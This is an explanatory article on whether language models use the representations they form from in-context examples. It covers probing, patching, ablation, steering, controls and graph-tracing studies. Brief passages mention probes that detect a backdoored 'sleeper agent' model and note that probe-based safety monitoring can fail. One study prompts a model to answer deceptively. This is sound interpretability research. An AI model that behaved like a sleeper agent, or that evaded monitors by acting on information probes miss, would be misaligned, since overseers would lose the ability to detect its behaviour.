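# Whether language models use the representations they form from in-context examples

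## What does it mean for a representation to be used or inert?

In-context learning is a language model's ability to adapt to examples or instructions in its prompt without changing its weights, the numbers fixed during training. As the model processes a prompt, it computes temporary numbers called activations. Researchers can often recover the structure of the examples from these activations, such as which task the examples illustrate or how a set of words relate to one another. A pattern in the activations that captures this structure is called an in-context representation. Researchers can recover a representation without knowing whether the model's later computation depends on it. If nothing in the model's response depends on it, the representation is inert.

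### How a transformer processes a prompt

Most current language models are transformers. Given the prompt "hot cold, tall short, big", a transformer first splits the text into tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. If each word and comma is one token, this prompt has seven. The model then replaces each token with a vector, a list of hundreds of numbers in a small model and thousands or more in a large one. This vector is the starting state of the residual stream, which the model keeps at each token position and updates as it processes the prompt.

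A stack of layers then revises these vectors. Each layer has a set of attention heads, which move information from one token to another, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at each token separately. Neither overwrites the stream. Each takes the current vector as input and adds its output back in. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, write one layer's work on a vector h as follows, leaving out some rescaling:

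h′ = h + Attn(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

After the last layer, the vector therefore equals the original token vector plus everything every head and MLP added to it. The model turns the final vector at the last token into a score for each vocabulary entry, then turns those scores into probabilities for the next token.

At the start, the stream for "big" carries information about that word alone. An attention head gives a weight to each token up to and including "big", extracts information from those tokens, and adds a weighted mix of it to the stream. If an earlier layer has already marked "cold" and "short" as opposites of the words before them, a head that puts most of its weight on those two tokens brings the mark over to "big". A later MLP can then combine "opposite" with "big" to raise the score of "small". This account is simplified, since real models spread the work over many heads and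 layers, but the parts do roughly these jobs.

If the prompt is "hot hot, tall tall, big" instead, a capable model continues with "big". The weights are the same in both runs, so anything the model has learned from the examples must be in its activations. Whenever in-context learning works, then, the model is using something in its activations. The open question is whether the pattern a researcher has decoded is what the model uses or a by-product.

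### Decodable information that no later step reads

To decode a property, researchers usually train a probe, a small classifier or linear map that predicts the property from activations. Suppose a probe on the stream at "big" recovers the number of complete pairs so far, which is two. Write the vector there as h = r + av, where a is the number of pairs, v is a fixed direction in the activation space and r is everything else. A probe can recover a as long as its weights respond to v and the rest of the vector does not drown the signal. An attention head has weights of its own. It multiplies the vector by a matrix W before doing anything else:

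Wh = Wr + aWv

If Wv is zero, the head behaves the same whatever a is. The probe can still decode the number of pairs, but that number has no effect on the head.

Representations can easily go unused. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel between layers and notes that a single head works with a small subspace, often of 64 or 128 dimensions. A head has three input matrices. If each keeps 128 dimensions of a 4,096-dimensional stream, the head takes nothing from at least 3,712 dimensions. Information also stays in the stream until a layer deletes it, so a quantity used by an early layer can remain long after its last use. Barez and colleagues call this "leftover" information.

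An MLP typically has about four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, so almost any direction affects some neuron slightly. In practice, then, calling a direction v "unread" means that changes along it alter the response too little to matter.

A representation can also be inert because of its position. The vector at "tall" can affect the word after "big" only through attention heads, so the final vector at "tall", computed after the last attention step, cannot influence that word. A probe may still recover plenty of information from it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports a similar pattern in vision transformers that count objects in images. Probes recovered the count accurately from the final-layer tokens for the objects, but replacing those activations with ones from another run did not affect the model's answer. In the middle layers, the same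 replacement flipped answers, although probes recovered little about the count there. Probe accuracy is therefore poor evidence of whether a part of the model matters.

### Deployable, inert and flexibly deployable

*Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) defines three terms. A representation is deployable for a particular context if it plays a causal role in the response to that context. Otherwise it is inert for that context, even if it can be decoded. It is flexibly deployable if it is deployable in contexts other than the one that gave rise to it, such as a new task later in the prompt. In the example above, the mark "opposite" is deployable if it helps to produce "small". If the prompt then asked what the pairs have in common, and the same mark helped to produce that answer, it would be flexibly deployable.

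A representation is "deployable" in this sense only if the model actually uses it, although the word suggests that potential use would be enough. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review of how several fields talk about representation, separates the two. An internal state can carry information, the information can be useful for a goal, and its format can be easy for later stages to process, whether or not the system uses it. For example, the signals leaving the retina carry useful information about an object's identity, but in a format that needs much further processing. A successful linear probe shows that information is present in a convenient format, but not that the system uses it.

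The neuroscience paper *Neural Representation and the Cortical Code* (deCharms and Zador, 2000), which Lepori and colleagues cite for the distinction, defines a representation by its content (the information a signal carries) and its function (the effect the signal can have on cognition and behaviour). It imagines two neurons that respond identically to moving images, but one has no axon, the fibre through which a neuron sends signals to other cells. An experimenter could learn as much by recording from either neuron. But the one without an axon affects nothing, and if it represents anything it does so "only for the experimentalist". The final vector at "tall" is much like this neuron in that it doesn't affect the model's prediction of the word after "big".

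For deCharms and Zador, a signal without a function is not properly a representation. Machine learning researchers mostly use the word for any internal state that carries information, so they can call a representation inert without contradiction. In 2023, the philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposed a stricter usage, under which a pattern of activations represents something only if the system uses the information the pattern carries about it to perform the task at hand. *Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that including the task in the definition makes claims about representation less general, and so less able to explain. Lepori and colleagues largely avoid this problem by including the task in their definition of "deployable" instead.

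What a signal represents depends on how it is used in a given context. deCharms and Zador give the example of a neuron finely tuned to complex sounds in a sleeping animal. During sleep, the neuron's signal serves only to startle the animal at a loud noise, so for the sleeping animal it indicates only a loud noise. The animal may use much more of the signal when awake.

Rats can also represent a feature of a sound without relying on it much to make a choice. In *Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions*, Pagan, Tang and colleagues (2024) played rats 1.3-second trains of sound pulses. Each pulse came from the left or right and was high or low in pitch. In some blocks of trials the rats had to judge which side had produced more pulses, and in others which pitch was more common. Activity in the frontal cortex carried information about both features in both kinds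 of block, but the rats' choices mostly followed the feature they had to judge.

The mathematics resembles that of the attention head. Let i be the direction in which a pulse pushes the neural activity, and s the "selection vector", which describes how the circuit's dynamics turn a push into movement towards a choice. To a linear approximation, the effect of the pulse on the choice is the dot product s · i. If s · i is close to zero, a pulse can show up clearly in the recordings but have little effect on the choice. A change of context can bring s · i close to zero by changing i, s, or both, and Pagan and colleagues found that individual rats differed in how much each change contributed. A representation may therefore become inert because it has changed or because the process that reads it has changed.

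### Four cases

The distinction between "used" and "inert" is still too coarse for judging experiments. Suppose a household has run out of milk and someone goes to the shop with a list in their coat pocket.

The list may not mention milk. In that case the information is absent, and nobody who searches the pocket will find it.

An inert representation is like a shopping list with "milk" on it that stays unread in the shopper's pocket while they fill a basket from habit. Anyone who searched the pocket could correctly report that the shopper was carrying a note about milk, but would be wrong to predict the contents of the basket from it.

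The shopper might take out the list and read "milk", but also remember the empty carton in the fridge. The shopper has then read the information but doesn't need it, because the memory would lead them to buy milk even without the list.

Finally, the shopper may read the list and have no other reminder. In that case, the shopper both reads the information and needs it, because they would not buy milk without the list.

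A representation can be used in one task and idle in another, just as a shopping list guides a shopper at the grocery store but goes unused at the pharmacy next door. It is flexibly deployable if the model can also use it for a different task, as when the shopper uses the same list that evening to decide what to cook.

| Case | Can a suitable probe recover it? | Effect of removing it | Status in that context |
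|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | No | None | Nothing to deploy |
| Present, unread | Yes | None | Inert |
| Read, redundant | Yes | Little or none | Deployable |
| Read, needed | Yes | The response changes | Deployable |

Both tests fail to distinguish unread information from redundant information, which causes much of the difficulty in this field. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, traces the problem to the counterfactual account of causation, on which an effect depends on a cause if the effect would not have occurred without it. When two causes are each sufficient, the effect depends on neither. A shopper who has milk on a list and also remembers the carton would still buy milk if either were missing, so neither counts as a cause, though together they explain the purchase. "Causal role" in the definition of deployable therefore has to mean more than "removing it changes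 the answer". Otherwise, information that the model reads would count as inert whenever other information was enough to produce the same answer.

The second route need not be active before the first is disabled. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) points to evidence that when researchers disable attention heads in a neural network, later components partly compensate, by an amount that varies from input to input.

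A small experiment shows how hard it can be to classify a representation as used or inert. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained two-layer transformers to close nested brackets in the right order. Probes recovered the nesting depth at each position, but removing the directions that encoded depth did not reduce accuracy on the harder versions of the task. Blocking the single attention link from a closing bracket to its matching opener cut accuracy on widely separated pairs by about 97 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points for a random link. However, interventions on the vectors that set the attention weights indicated that the depth and distance directions are used in computing where attention goes. The model therefore seems to use depth information but can do without it.

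It is also hard to tell from a wrong answer whether a model used a representation. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) trained a probe on a language model's final layer to predict the right candidate on trials where the model had picked the wrong one. The probe succeeded 73.9% of the time, 37 times chance. The paper takes this as support for the idea that the information was present but not used. That may be so, but the model could also have read the correct value and given more weight to a competing one, in which case it did use the information.

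These differences matter when people use a model's activations to explain, change or monitor its behaviour. Information the model does not read cannot explain what it does. Deleting redundant information will not stop a behaviour, because the model can still produce it by the other route. Monitoring is a little less demanding, since an alarm only has to correlate with the behaviour it is meant to catch. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 case in which simple linear probes detected hidden harmful behaviour in a "sleeper agent", a model that behaves normally until a trigger appears, although the data used to fit the probes contained neither the trigger nor the harm. But if the model does not act on what the probe detects, nothing in its computation ensures that the correlation will hold. Barez and colleagues list judging a model's safety from probe results as an inappropriate use of probing.

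## How can one test whether a model uses a representation?

Researchers test whether a representation is deployable or inert by intervening on it. While the model runs, they replace an activation, delete part of it or add something to it, then compare the model's answer with the one it gives without the intervention. If the answer changes in the way the representation's content predicts, the model probably uses the representation. If the answer doesn't change, the representation may be inert or redundant, or the intervention may have missed its target.

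### Probing

Most studies first use a probe to find something to intervene on. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model marks its examples as opposites. They run many prompts of opposites, like "hot cold, tall short, big", and many of repeated words, like "hot hot, tall tall, big", and save the activation h at one layer and position in each run. They then fit the probe, a weight vector w and a number b, so that w · h + b is positive for opposites and negative for repetitions. If the probe also sorts new prompts correctly, the activation carries information that separates the two kinds.

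That information need not be the rule itself. The probe may only respond to the same word appearing twice, and it may also have memorised which words tend to go with which label. To measure memorisation, researchers fit a second probe on a control task, which gives each word a fixed random label. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026) uses selectivity instead of raw accuracy to follow 12 linguistic properties through a model's training.

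If a linear probe fails to find a property, the property may be absent or encoded in a form that a linear map cannot read. A more flexible probe only partly settles this, because it may compute the property itself from other information. Barez and colleagues cite a 2025 result in which a complex enough mapping matched even a randomly initialised network to the algorithm the researchers were looking for.

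### Activation patching

Activation patching directly tests whether a model uses a representation. *PatchLens* (2026) describes it as three runs of the model. In the first, the model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and in the second, it completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The third run repeats the Colosseum prompt, but the activation at one layer and position is replaced with the one from the Eiffel Tower run. If the output shifts towards "Paris", that activation carries information about the landmark that the model can use.

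The same method works for in-context examples. Let the clean prompt be "hot cold, tall short, big" and the corrupt prompt "hot hot, tall tall, big". A convenient measure is the model's score for "small" minus its score for "big". These raw scores are called logits, and a logit difference of 3.0 means that the model considers "small" about 20 times as likely as "big". Suppose the difference is 3.0 on the clean prompt and −1.0 on the corrupt one, and that copying one clean activation into the corrupt run raises it to 2.0. The normalized patch effect is the share of the gap that the patch closes:

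(patched − corrupt) / (clean − corrupt) = (2.0 − (−1.0)) / (3.0 − (−1.0)) = 3.0 / 4.0 = 0.75

An effect of 0 means that the patch did nothing, and 1 means that it fully restored the clean result. The effect can also fall below 0 or rise above 1, and it becomes erratic when the clean and corrupt values are close together. For example, a clean value of 0.5, a corrupt value of 0.4 and a patched value of 0.9 give an effect of 5. If one activation passes its information to the next, both can have an effect of 0.75, so this score doesn't mean that an activation accounts for three quarters of the result.

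*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains that the direction of copying matters. Copying a clean activation into the corrupt run tests whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying a corrupt activation into the clean run tests whether the clean one was necessary. Suppose heads A and B both signal that the examples are opposites, and either signal is enough. Corrupting A changes nothing, because B still works, but restoring A in the corrupt run brings back "small". If the model instead needs both signals, corrupting A breaks the behaviour, and restoring A alone does not bring it back.

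Restoring an activation can therefore reveal redundant information, which removal tends to miss. But both tests can miss a head that the model uses. Suppose the model needs a signal from a third head, C, as well as one from either A or B. Corrupting A has no effect because B remains, and restoring A has no effect because C is still corrupt. Only patching several heads at once would show that the model uses A.

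A patch also tests only the difference between two prompts. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, patching "The Colosseum is in" with activations from "The Louvre is in" traces information about the landmark, while patching with activations from an Italian version of the sentence traces information about its language. If a patch between two English prompts has no effect, the model may still use the language of the prompt.

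### Removing heads and subspaces

Ablation needs only one prompt. To ablate an attention head, a researcher replaces its output with zeros, with its average over many prompts, or with its output on another prompt. Zeros are the crudest choice because zero has no special role in the model. If later layers depend on a constant part of the head's output, zeroing the output removes that part too, and the model's answer may change for reasons unrelated to the examples.

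If ablating an attention head changes the model's answer, the answer depended on something in that head's output. But a head can carry several kinds of information, so the result does not show which one mattered. If the answer stays the same, the model may not have used the head's output, or the same information may have been available elsewhere.

Projection is more selective. It deletes only the part of an activation that lies along a chosen direction, such as a probe's weight vector w:

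h̃ = h − ((h · w) / ‖w‖²) w

For h = (3, 4) and w = (1, 1), the dot product is 7 and the squared length of w is 2, so the formula subtracts 3.5 × (1, 1) and leaves (−0.5, 0.5). The dot product of w with this new vector is 0, as it is with every activation after the projection, so the probe gives the same output for every prompt. To remove a whole subspace, one repeats the projection for each of a set of perpendicular directions that span it.

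Removing one direction often leaves the property decodable from others, so amnesic probing repeats the removal. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) fitted a linear probe, projected out the directions it used, and fitted a new probe to what remained. They continued until a new probe's accuracy was no more than one percentage point above that of always guessing the most common label. They then passed the altered activation to the rest of the model and measured how well the model predicted words.

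They used BERT, a model that fills in words using the text on both sides. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. The table shows four of the six properties they tested, with accuracies in per cent.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy before | After erasing the property | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (coarse) | 92.3 | 264 | 94.1 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
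| Named entities | 93.5 | 133 | 94.0 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.0 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| Grammatical dependency | 76.0 | 738 | 94.1 | 7.1 | 12.3 |

Erasing part of speech did far more damage than removing random directions, so the model was using something in the erased subspace. Phrase starts were also easy to decode (always guessing the most common label would have been right only 59.3% of the time), but erasing them did no harm. The result for grammatical dependency is much harder to interpret, because erasing it removed 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's activations, and removing that many at random is almost as destructive.

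The null result for phrase starts comes from a narrow test. Elazar and colleagues erased the information from the final layer's output, just before the model chose a word, and they suggest that earlier layers may already have used it. The word to be predicted was also visible in the input. When they hid it, erasing phrase starts lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, while erasing random directions lowered it to 57.5%. This small effect suggests that the model may make slight use of the same kind of information when the word is hidden, even if it doesn't when the word is visible.

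Erasure can also remove information other than its target. Word position, for example, correlates with grammatical role, so erasing one may damage the other. Elazar and colleagues checked for this by giving the correct labels back to the model and retraining its last step. Accuracy recovered fully for part of speech but reached only 73.8% for grammatical dependency, so erasing dependency information had also destroyed other useful information.

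### Steering

Steering adds a vector to an activation:

h ← h + αv

Here v is the chosen direction and α sets how much of it is added. A researcher could take v to be the average activation on prompts with opposites minus the average on prompts with repetitions, add αv to the activation while the model reads a repetition prompt, and see whether the answer changes from "big" to "small".

If pushing the model's activations along a direction v changes the output, the later layers can respond to v. This doesn't show that the model normally uses v, because the push may be much larger than any difference that arises on real prompts. If the output doesn't change, the model may ignore v, or the push may have been too weak, in the wrong layer, or slightly off the direction that matters.

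Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, scaled the push to the length of the activation. They studied facts such as Paris being part of France, and extracted a direction for each parent category. To move Paris to Germany, they subtracted the "part of France" direction and added the "part of Germany" one:

h ← h + β‖h‖(v_Germany − v_France)

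They applied this at every layer and counted it as a success if the model then gave "Germany" a higher probability than "France". On Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta, the success rate averaged 56%.

### Controls

An intervention may change the answer just because it disturbs the model. The usual control is to remove a random subspace of the same size, but this can be too weak. In a space of d dimensions, a random subspace of k dimensions contains on average only k/d of the variation in the activations. For 10 directions out of 4,096, that is about 0.24%. The directions a probe finds may contain much more, in which case removing them changes the activation more, regardless of what they represent. A stricter control changes the activation by a similar amount.

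Researchers who test a representation by adding a vector can easily compare it with a random vector of the same length. When Sakata and colleagues replaced each steering vector on Llama 3.1 8B with one, the success rate fell from 56% to 0.14%, so the effect depended on the vectors' direction as well as their length.

Shuffling the labels tests whether a decoding method has found the intended relation. Sakata and colleagues decoded the correct parent category 74–84% of the time across four models, but accuracy fell below 2% when they shuffled the parent labels among items at the same level of the hierarchy. The method had therefore learned which child belongs to which parent, not merely how to tell lower levels from higher ones.

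These three controls guard against false positives. A claim that the model does not use a representation also needs a positive control, in which the researcher runs the same intervention, at the same layer and strength, in a case where the model is known to use the representation. If the answer changes there but not in the case of interest, the null result is evidence that the model does not use the representation in the case of interest. If the answer changes in neither case, the intervention may not work.

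### How interventions mislead

Later layers can hide the damage done by an ablation. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) had a seven-billion-parameter language model from Google DeepMind complete factual statements, and replaced the output of one layer's attention heads with outputs from other prompts. A later attention layer often contributed more to the original answer than before, and some late MLPs that normally lower the leading answer's score lowered it less. In the middle layers, the two effects together restored about 70% of the lost score.

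Suppose an attention layer adds 2.0 to the score of the correct answer. If later layers repair 70% of the loss when it is removed, the final score falls by only 0.6, and a researcher who looks only at the output will underestimate what the layer did. McGrath and colleagues distinguish the direct effect (2.0 here), measured with every other component held at its original output, from the total effect (0.6), measured with the later layers allowed to change.

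This comparison has limited use for representations of earlier examples. Information at an earlier token can reach the answer only through attention heads, so its direct effect is always zero. A researcher can instead use path patching, which changes the input to one component and leaves the inputs to all the others unchanged. If a later head's output changes when it receives the altered activation, that head reads the information, even if the final answer stays the same.

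Patching a subspace can also make an inert direction look as if the model uses it. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how with a tiny network that copies its input x to its output. It has three hidden units:

(h₁, h₂, h₃) = (x, 0, x)

output = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃

Only h₃ carries the input to the output. Unit h₁ varies with the input, but its output weight is zero. Unit h₂ could affect the output but is always zero, so Makelov and colleagues call it dormant.

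Patching along a direction v changes only the part of the activation that lies along v:

h_patched = h + (v · h_source − v · h) v

An input of 1 gives h = (1, 0, 1), and an input of 5 gives h_source = (5, 0, 5). The unit vector v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 points equally along h₁ and h₂. Patching h from h_source along v adds (2, 2, 0) and gives (3, 2, 1). The output is now 0 × 3 + 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5, the same as for an input of 5. Patching h₁ or h₂ alone would not have changed the output. The patch along v changes it because the difference in h₁ between the two inputs makes h₂ nonzero, which never happens on a real input.

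Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 Small. The model has to finish a sentence in which Mary and John visit a shop and John hands a bottle of milk to someone, so the right next word is "Mary". They patched activations between versions of the sentence with the names in different orders, and measured how much the patch reduced the correct name's lead in logits. Patching a whole MLP in the middle of the network increased the lead by 8%. Patching a single direction in the same MLP, which they found by searching for one that changed the answer, reduced the lead by 46.7%. When they dropped the part of that direction that the MLP's output weights map to zero, the reduction fell to 13.5%.

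Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that dropping the part of a direction that the network ignores is a test that also rejects good directions. In the tiny network, the unit h₃ carries the signal, but when they apply the test to it, only 20% of the effect remains and the output is 1.8 instead of 5. They do not rescale the shortened vector to unit length. Rescaling restores the full effect, but it does so for the misleading direction too, because a network with one output responds to only one direction in its hidden layer. With or without rescaling, the test cannot distinguish the good direction from the misleading one in this network.

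Wu and colleagues also point out that the patches in GPT-2's MLPs changed at most 4.2% of the model's answers, which they see as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues address this kind of objection in their own paper. They argue that several components usually contribute to an answer, so a component matters if patching it removes about half of the lead, even if that rarely changes the answer by itself.

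The stronger evidence is that patching one direction had a large effect while patching the whole MLP had almost none. Patching the whole MLP inserts an activation that the model produced, whereas patching one direction combines parts of two activations and can produce a state the model never reaches by itself. The MLP might instead contain two signals that normally cancel out, but Makelov and colleagues consider this unlikely. Their search also found a direction in the residual stream that passed the test. Patching it removed 140.7% of the lead, so the model favoured the wrong name on average. Patching still removed 127.5% after they dropped the ignored part of the direction.

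Steering with a long vector, setting activations to zero and deleting many directions at once can push activations outside their normal range. The answer may then change because the model is malfunctioning. To detect this, researchers can check whether the output is still well formed, how much of the activation's length they removed, and how far the probabilities of unrelated words moved.

Late in the network, a high patch effect shows that the answer is present but reveals little about how the model reached it. The model computes its next-word scores from the final vector at the last position, so copying that whole vector gives a patch effect of exactly 1 on any task. A little earlier, the vector may already contain a nearly finished prediction, so copying it can also give a high patch effect.

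One way around this is to choose prompts where copying the rule and copying the answer give different results. Suppose a researcher copies one head's output from a run on "hot cold, tall short, big" into a run on "hot hot, tall tall, fast". The model should answer "slow" if the output carries the rule "opposite", and "small" if it carries the answer to the first prompt.

### Studies in which decodability and causal effect come apart

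In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined a probe that separates true statements from false ones in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a Google language model. They told the model to answer deceptively and asked it whether each of a set of factual statements was true or false. The probe still separated the two kinds of statement almost perfectly.

They used a sparse autoencoder to break the activation into smaller pieces. This network rewrites an activation as a sum of a few "features" from a dictionary of 16,384. Each feature has a fixed direction and a strength that depends on the prompt. They ranked the features by how closely their directions matched the probe, and separately by how sensitive the model's preference for "True" over "False" was to small changes in them. The top 100 features in each ranking had only 12 in common, although chance would give fewer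 than one.

They then removed sets of features and counted how often the model's answer flipped. Removing 16 features that ranked highly on both lists flipped 13% of answers, and removing 54 flipped 27%. Removing the same number of features that ranked highly only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. The model still always answered "True" or "False", so it had not simply broken down.

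How much of the activation was removed does not explain the difference. The 16 features that best matched the probe made up 13.9% of the activation's length, compared with 5.7% for the 16 shared features, yet removing the probe-matched features flipped about half as many answers. The random features are a weaker comparison, since removing them barely changed the model's output probabilities.

The paper's title overstates its results. Removing the probe's whole direction flipped 18.1% of answers, so the model does use something along it. When Tiwari and colleagues chose the features on one half of the statements and tested them on the other, the gap also narrowed, to 12.2% for shared features and 8.5% for probe-only ones. The study shows that a feature's match with a probe poorly predicts how much the model depends on it, but not that the probe-only features have no effect.

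Ranking features by sensitivity to small changes was also a poor guide, since removing the top-ranked features flipped only 5.4% of answers. Such rankings estimate the effect of a tiny change, but removing a feature can be a large change. Wang and colleagues used a similar sensitivity measure to follow two models through training. In one of them, part of speech became easier to decode and stayed that way, while the loss on next-word prediction was most sensitive to the corresponding subspace early in training and less so later. Decodability and sensitivity can therefore change differently during training, although neither settles whether the model uses the information.

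Sakata and colleagues found a wider gap between decoding and steering. In Qwen3 14B, a language model from Alibaba, they could decode the correct parent of a biological category (for example, that a dolphin is a cetacean) from the activations 80% of the time. Steering along the same directions changed the model's preference only 12% of the time. For Llama 3.2 3B, the figures were 90% and 65%.

Sakata and colleagues tested only facts that the models could already answer correctly, so Qwen3 14B must have some way of getting the parent category. They also tuned the method separately for each model, so a badly chosen strength is a less likely explanation for the low success rate. The model may rely on other directions, or other copies of the information may outweigh the intervention. Either could explain the low success rate, so the result is weak evidence that the model doesn't use the information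 itself.

### What a demonstration of inertness would need

Suppose a researcher claims that a model represents the rule "opposite" but does not use it in a new task later in the prompt. The researcher must first decode the rule while the model is doing the new task, from a layer and position where it is still available to later computation. Decoding it during the original task would not be enough, because the model might no longer represent the rule by then.

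Researchers must then show that the intervention removed or replaced the information. A newly fitted probe should fail to recover it from the altered activations or from later layers, which might rebuild the rule from the examples or from copies at other positions. A linear probe can miss information stored in a nonlinear form, so replacing the whole activation is a useful check in addition to projection.

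To look for redundant routes, a researcher should copy activations in both directions, for single components and for groups of them. Path patching can show whether the heads most likely to read the rule respond to it. If they do, the representation is redundant in that context rather than inert.

The positive control should be as close to the test as possible. Ideally, the same patch changes the answer in the original task but not in the new one. Because a real influence may be too small to change the chosen word, the researcher should also use a graded measure, such as the logit difference, and report how large an effect the data can rule out. A patch effect of 0.70 in the original task and 0.02 in the new one, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.03 to 0.07, would be good evidence that this representation has little or no influence on the new task. If the interval around 0.02 ran from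 −0.40 to 0.44, it would be too wide to rule out a substantial influence.

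## What structure forms when a model reads a random walk, and what produces it?

Much of the dispute over whether models use their in-context representations concerns one task, graph tracing. A language model reads a long string of ordinary words whose order follows a hidden graph, a set of points (nodes) with links (edges) between some of them. In *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that the model's activations for the words gradually take on the shape of the graph. They concluded that the model learns the graph first and then uses it to predict the next word. On a rival account, the shape is a by-product of attention heads that copy information from each word to the next.

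### The graph tracing task

In the main experiment, Park and colleagues placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple", "bird", "sand" and "math", at random on a 4×4 grid. Two words are neighbours if one is directly above, below or beside the other. A random walk starts at one word and keeps moving to a random neighbour, which produces a string like "apple bird milk sand sun plane opera". The prompt is a walk of about 1,400 words, with no instructions or description of the grid. Llama 3.1 8B has to continue the walk.

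Any neighbour of the last word is a correct continuation, so Park and colleagues measured accuracy as the total probability the model gives to all the neighbours. If the last word has two neighbours and the model gives them 50% and 30%, its accuracy at that step is 80%. Arditi (2026) repeated the experiment in the ICLR Blogposts article *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* and found that accuracy rose to about 90% after roughly 1,000 words. A model that spread its probability evenly over the 16 words would score a little under 20%.

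To look for the grid inside the model, Park and colleagues recorded the residual stream after layer 26 of 32. For each word, they averaged the vectors from its occurrences in the last 50 positions, which gave 16 vectors of 4,096 numbers each. They plotted these in two dimensions using principal component analysis (PCA). PCA subtracts the average of all 16 vectors, leaving only the differences between words. It then finds the direction along which the words are most spread out, called the first principal component. The second principal component is the direction at right angles to the first with the most remaining spread. A word's positions along these two directions are its coordinates on the plot. PCA receives no information about the grid, so if a grid appears, it comes from the activations.

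### Grids, rings, hexagons and weekdays

With little context, the plot shows no clear grid. By the end of the walk, the 16 words form the word map, a recognisable 4×4 grid somewhat squashed at the edges.

Park and colleagues found the same for words on a ring, where the prompt consisted of random pairs of neighbours instead of a continuous walk. In one ring, "apple" and "orange" were close together at layer 6, reflecting their meanings, but almost opposite each other at layer 26, reflecting their positions on the ring. Maps also formed for 30 words arranged in a honeycomb, and in four other models, from Llama 3.2 1B to Gemma 2 9B.

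Lepori and colleagues reproduced the effect in the newer Gemma 3 models and in OLMo 2, using grids and straight lines of up to 25 words. But for some combinations of model and graph, the map formed early and then degraded as the prompt grew. Park and colleagues also note that brain scans of people who had watched random walks over a graph of pictures showed a similar structure in the hippocampal–entorhinal region.

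Unlike the words in these experiments, the days of the week already have an order, and language models tend to arrange them in a circle in that order. Park and colleagues shuffled the seven days onto a new ring and gave the model random pairs of neighbours from it. At layer 21, the first two principal components still showed the calendar circle, and the new ring appeared only in the third and fourth. The model's predictions nevertheless shifted from calendar order to the new order as the prompt grew. The most prominent structure in the activations therefore did not match the model's answers, so a pattern's prominence on a PCA plot is a poor guide to whether the model uses it.

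### Measuring the map

Plots can mislead, so Park and colleagues also measured the Dirichlet energy:

E = Σ ‖h_i − h_j‖², summed over all pairs of neighbours i and j

Here h_i is the average vector for word i. The energy is low when neighbouring words on the graph have similar vectors, but it also falls if all the vectors shrink, and it is zero if they are all identical. Lepori and colleagues therefore divide it by the same sum over all pairs of words, which gives the neighbours' share of the total squared distance.

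They also use distance correlation, which here means the correlation between how far apart two words' vectors are and the number of steps between the words on the graph. (Statisticians use the same name for a different quantity.) The correlation is 1 if distance in the activations grows exactly in line with distance on the graph, and near 0 if the two are unrelated. Unlike the energy, it also depends on how the model arranges words that are not neighbours.

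In Llama 3.1 8B, the energy reached its minimum shortly before accuracy began to rise steeply. Park and colleagues saw this order in every model and graph they tried, and inferred that the model learns the structure before it can make valid predictions. The timing is consistent with that inference but does not establish it, because both changes could result from the same accumulating evidence about which words follow which. The map might just need less of that evidence than accurate predictions do.

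Park and colleagues also tested whether the model could be copying neighbours from earlier in the prompt. They assumed that a copying model would answer correctly once the current word had appeared before. If each of n words is equally likely at every draw, the chance that a given word has appeared within l draws is

1 − ((n − 1)/n)^l

In 100 draws from 50 words, a given word has an 87% chance of appearing at least once and a 60% chance of appearing at least twice. Neither probability curve matched the model's accuracy, which rose slowly at first and then much faster. This mismatch is evidence against perfect copying after one or two examples, but not against copying that becomes more reliable with more examples.

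The energy does not always fall as the map becomes clearer, either. In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B on a 16-word ring. The PCA plot showed only part of the ring after 200 words and a clear ring after 1,400, yet their normalised energy did not fall (0.785 at short context, 0.828 ± 0.076 at 1,400 words). A PCA plot shows only the two directions with the most spread, whereas the energy adds up differences in all 4,096 dimensions. A ring can therefore become clearer on the plot without neighbours moving closer together overall.

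### The energy-minimisation hypothesis

Park and colleagues suggest that as the model reads, it runs something like an optimisation process to find representations with low Dirichlet energy. Researchers had already proposed that in-context learning works by implicit optimisation in small artificial tasks, such as fitting a line to points. Park and colleagues' formal hypothesis is only that the energy falls as the prompt gets longer.

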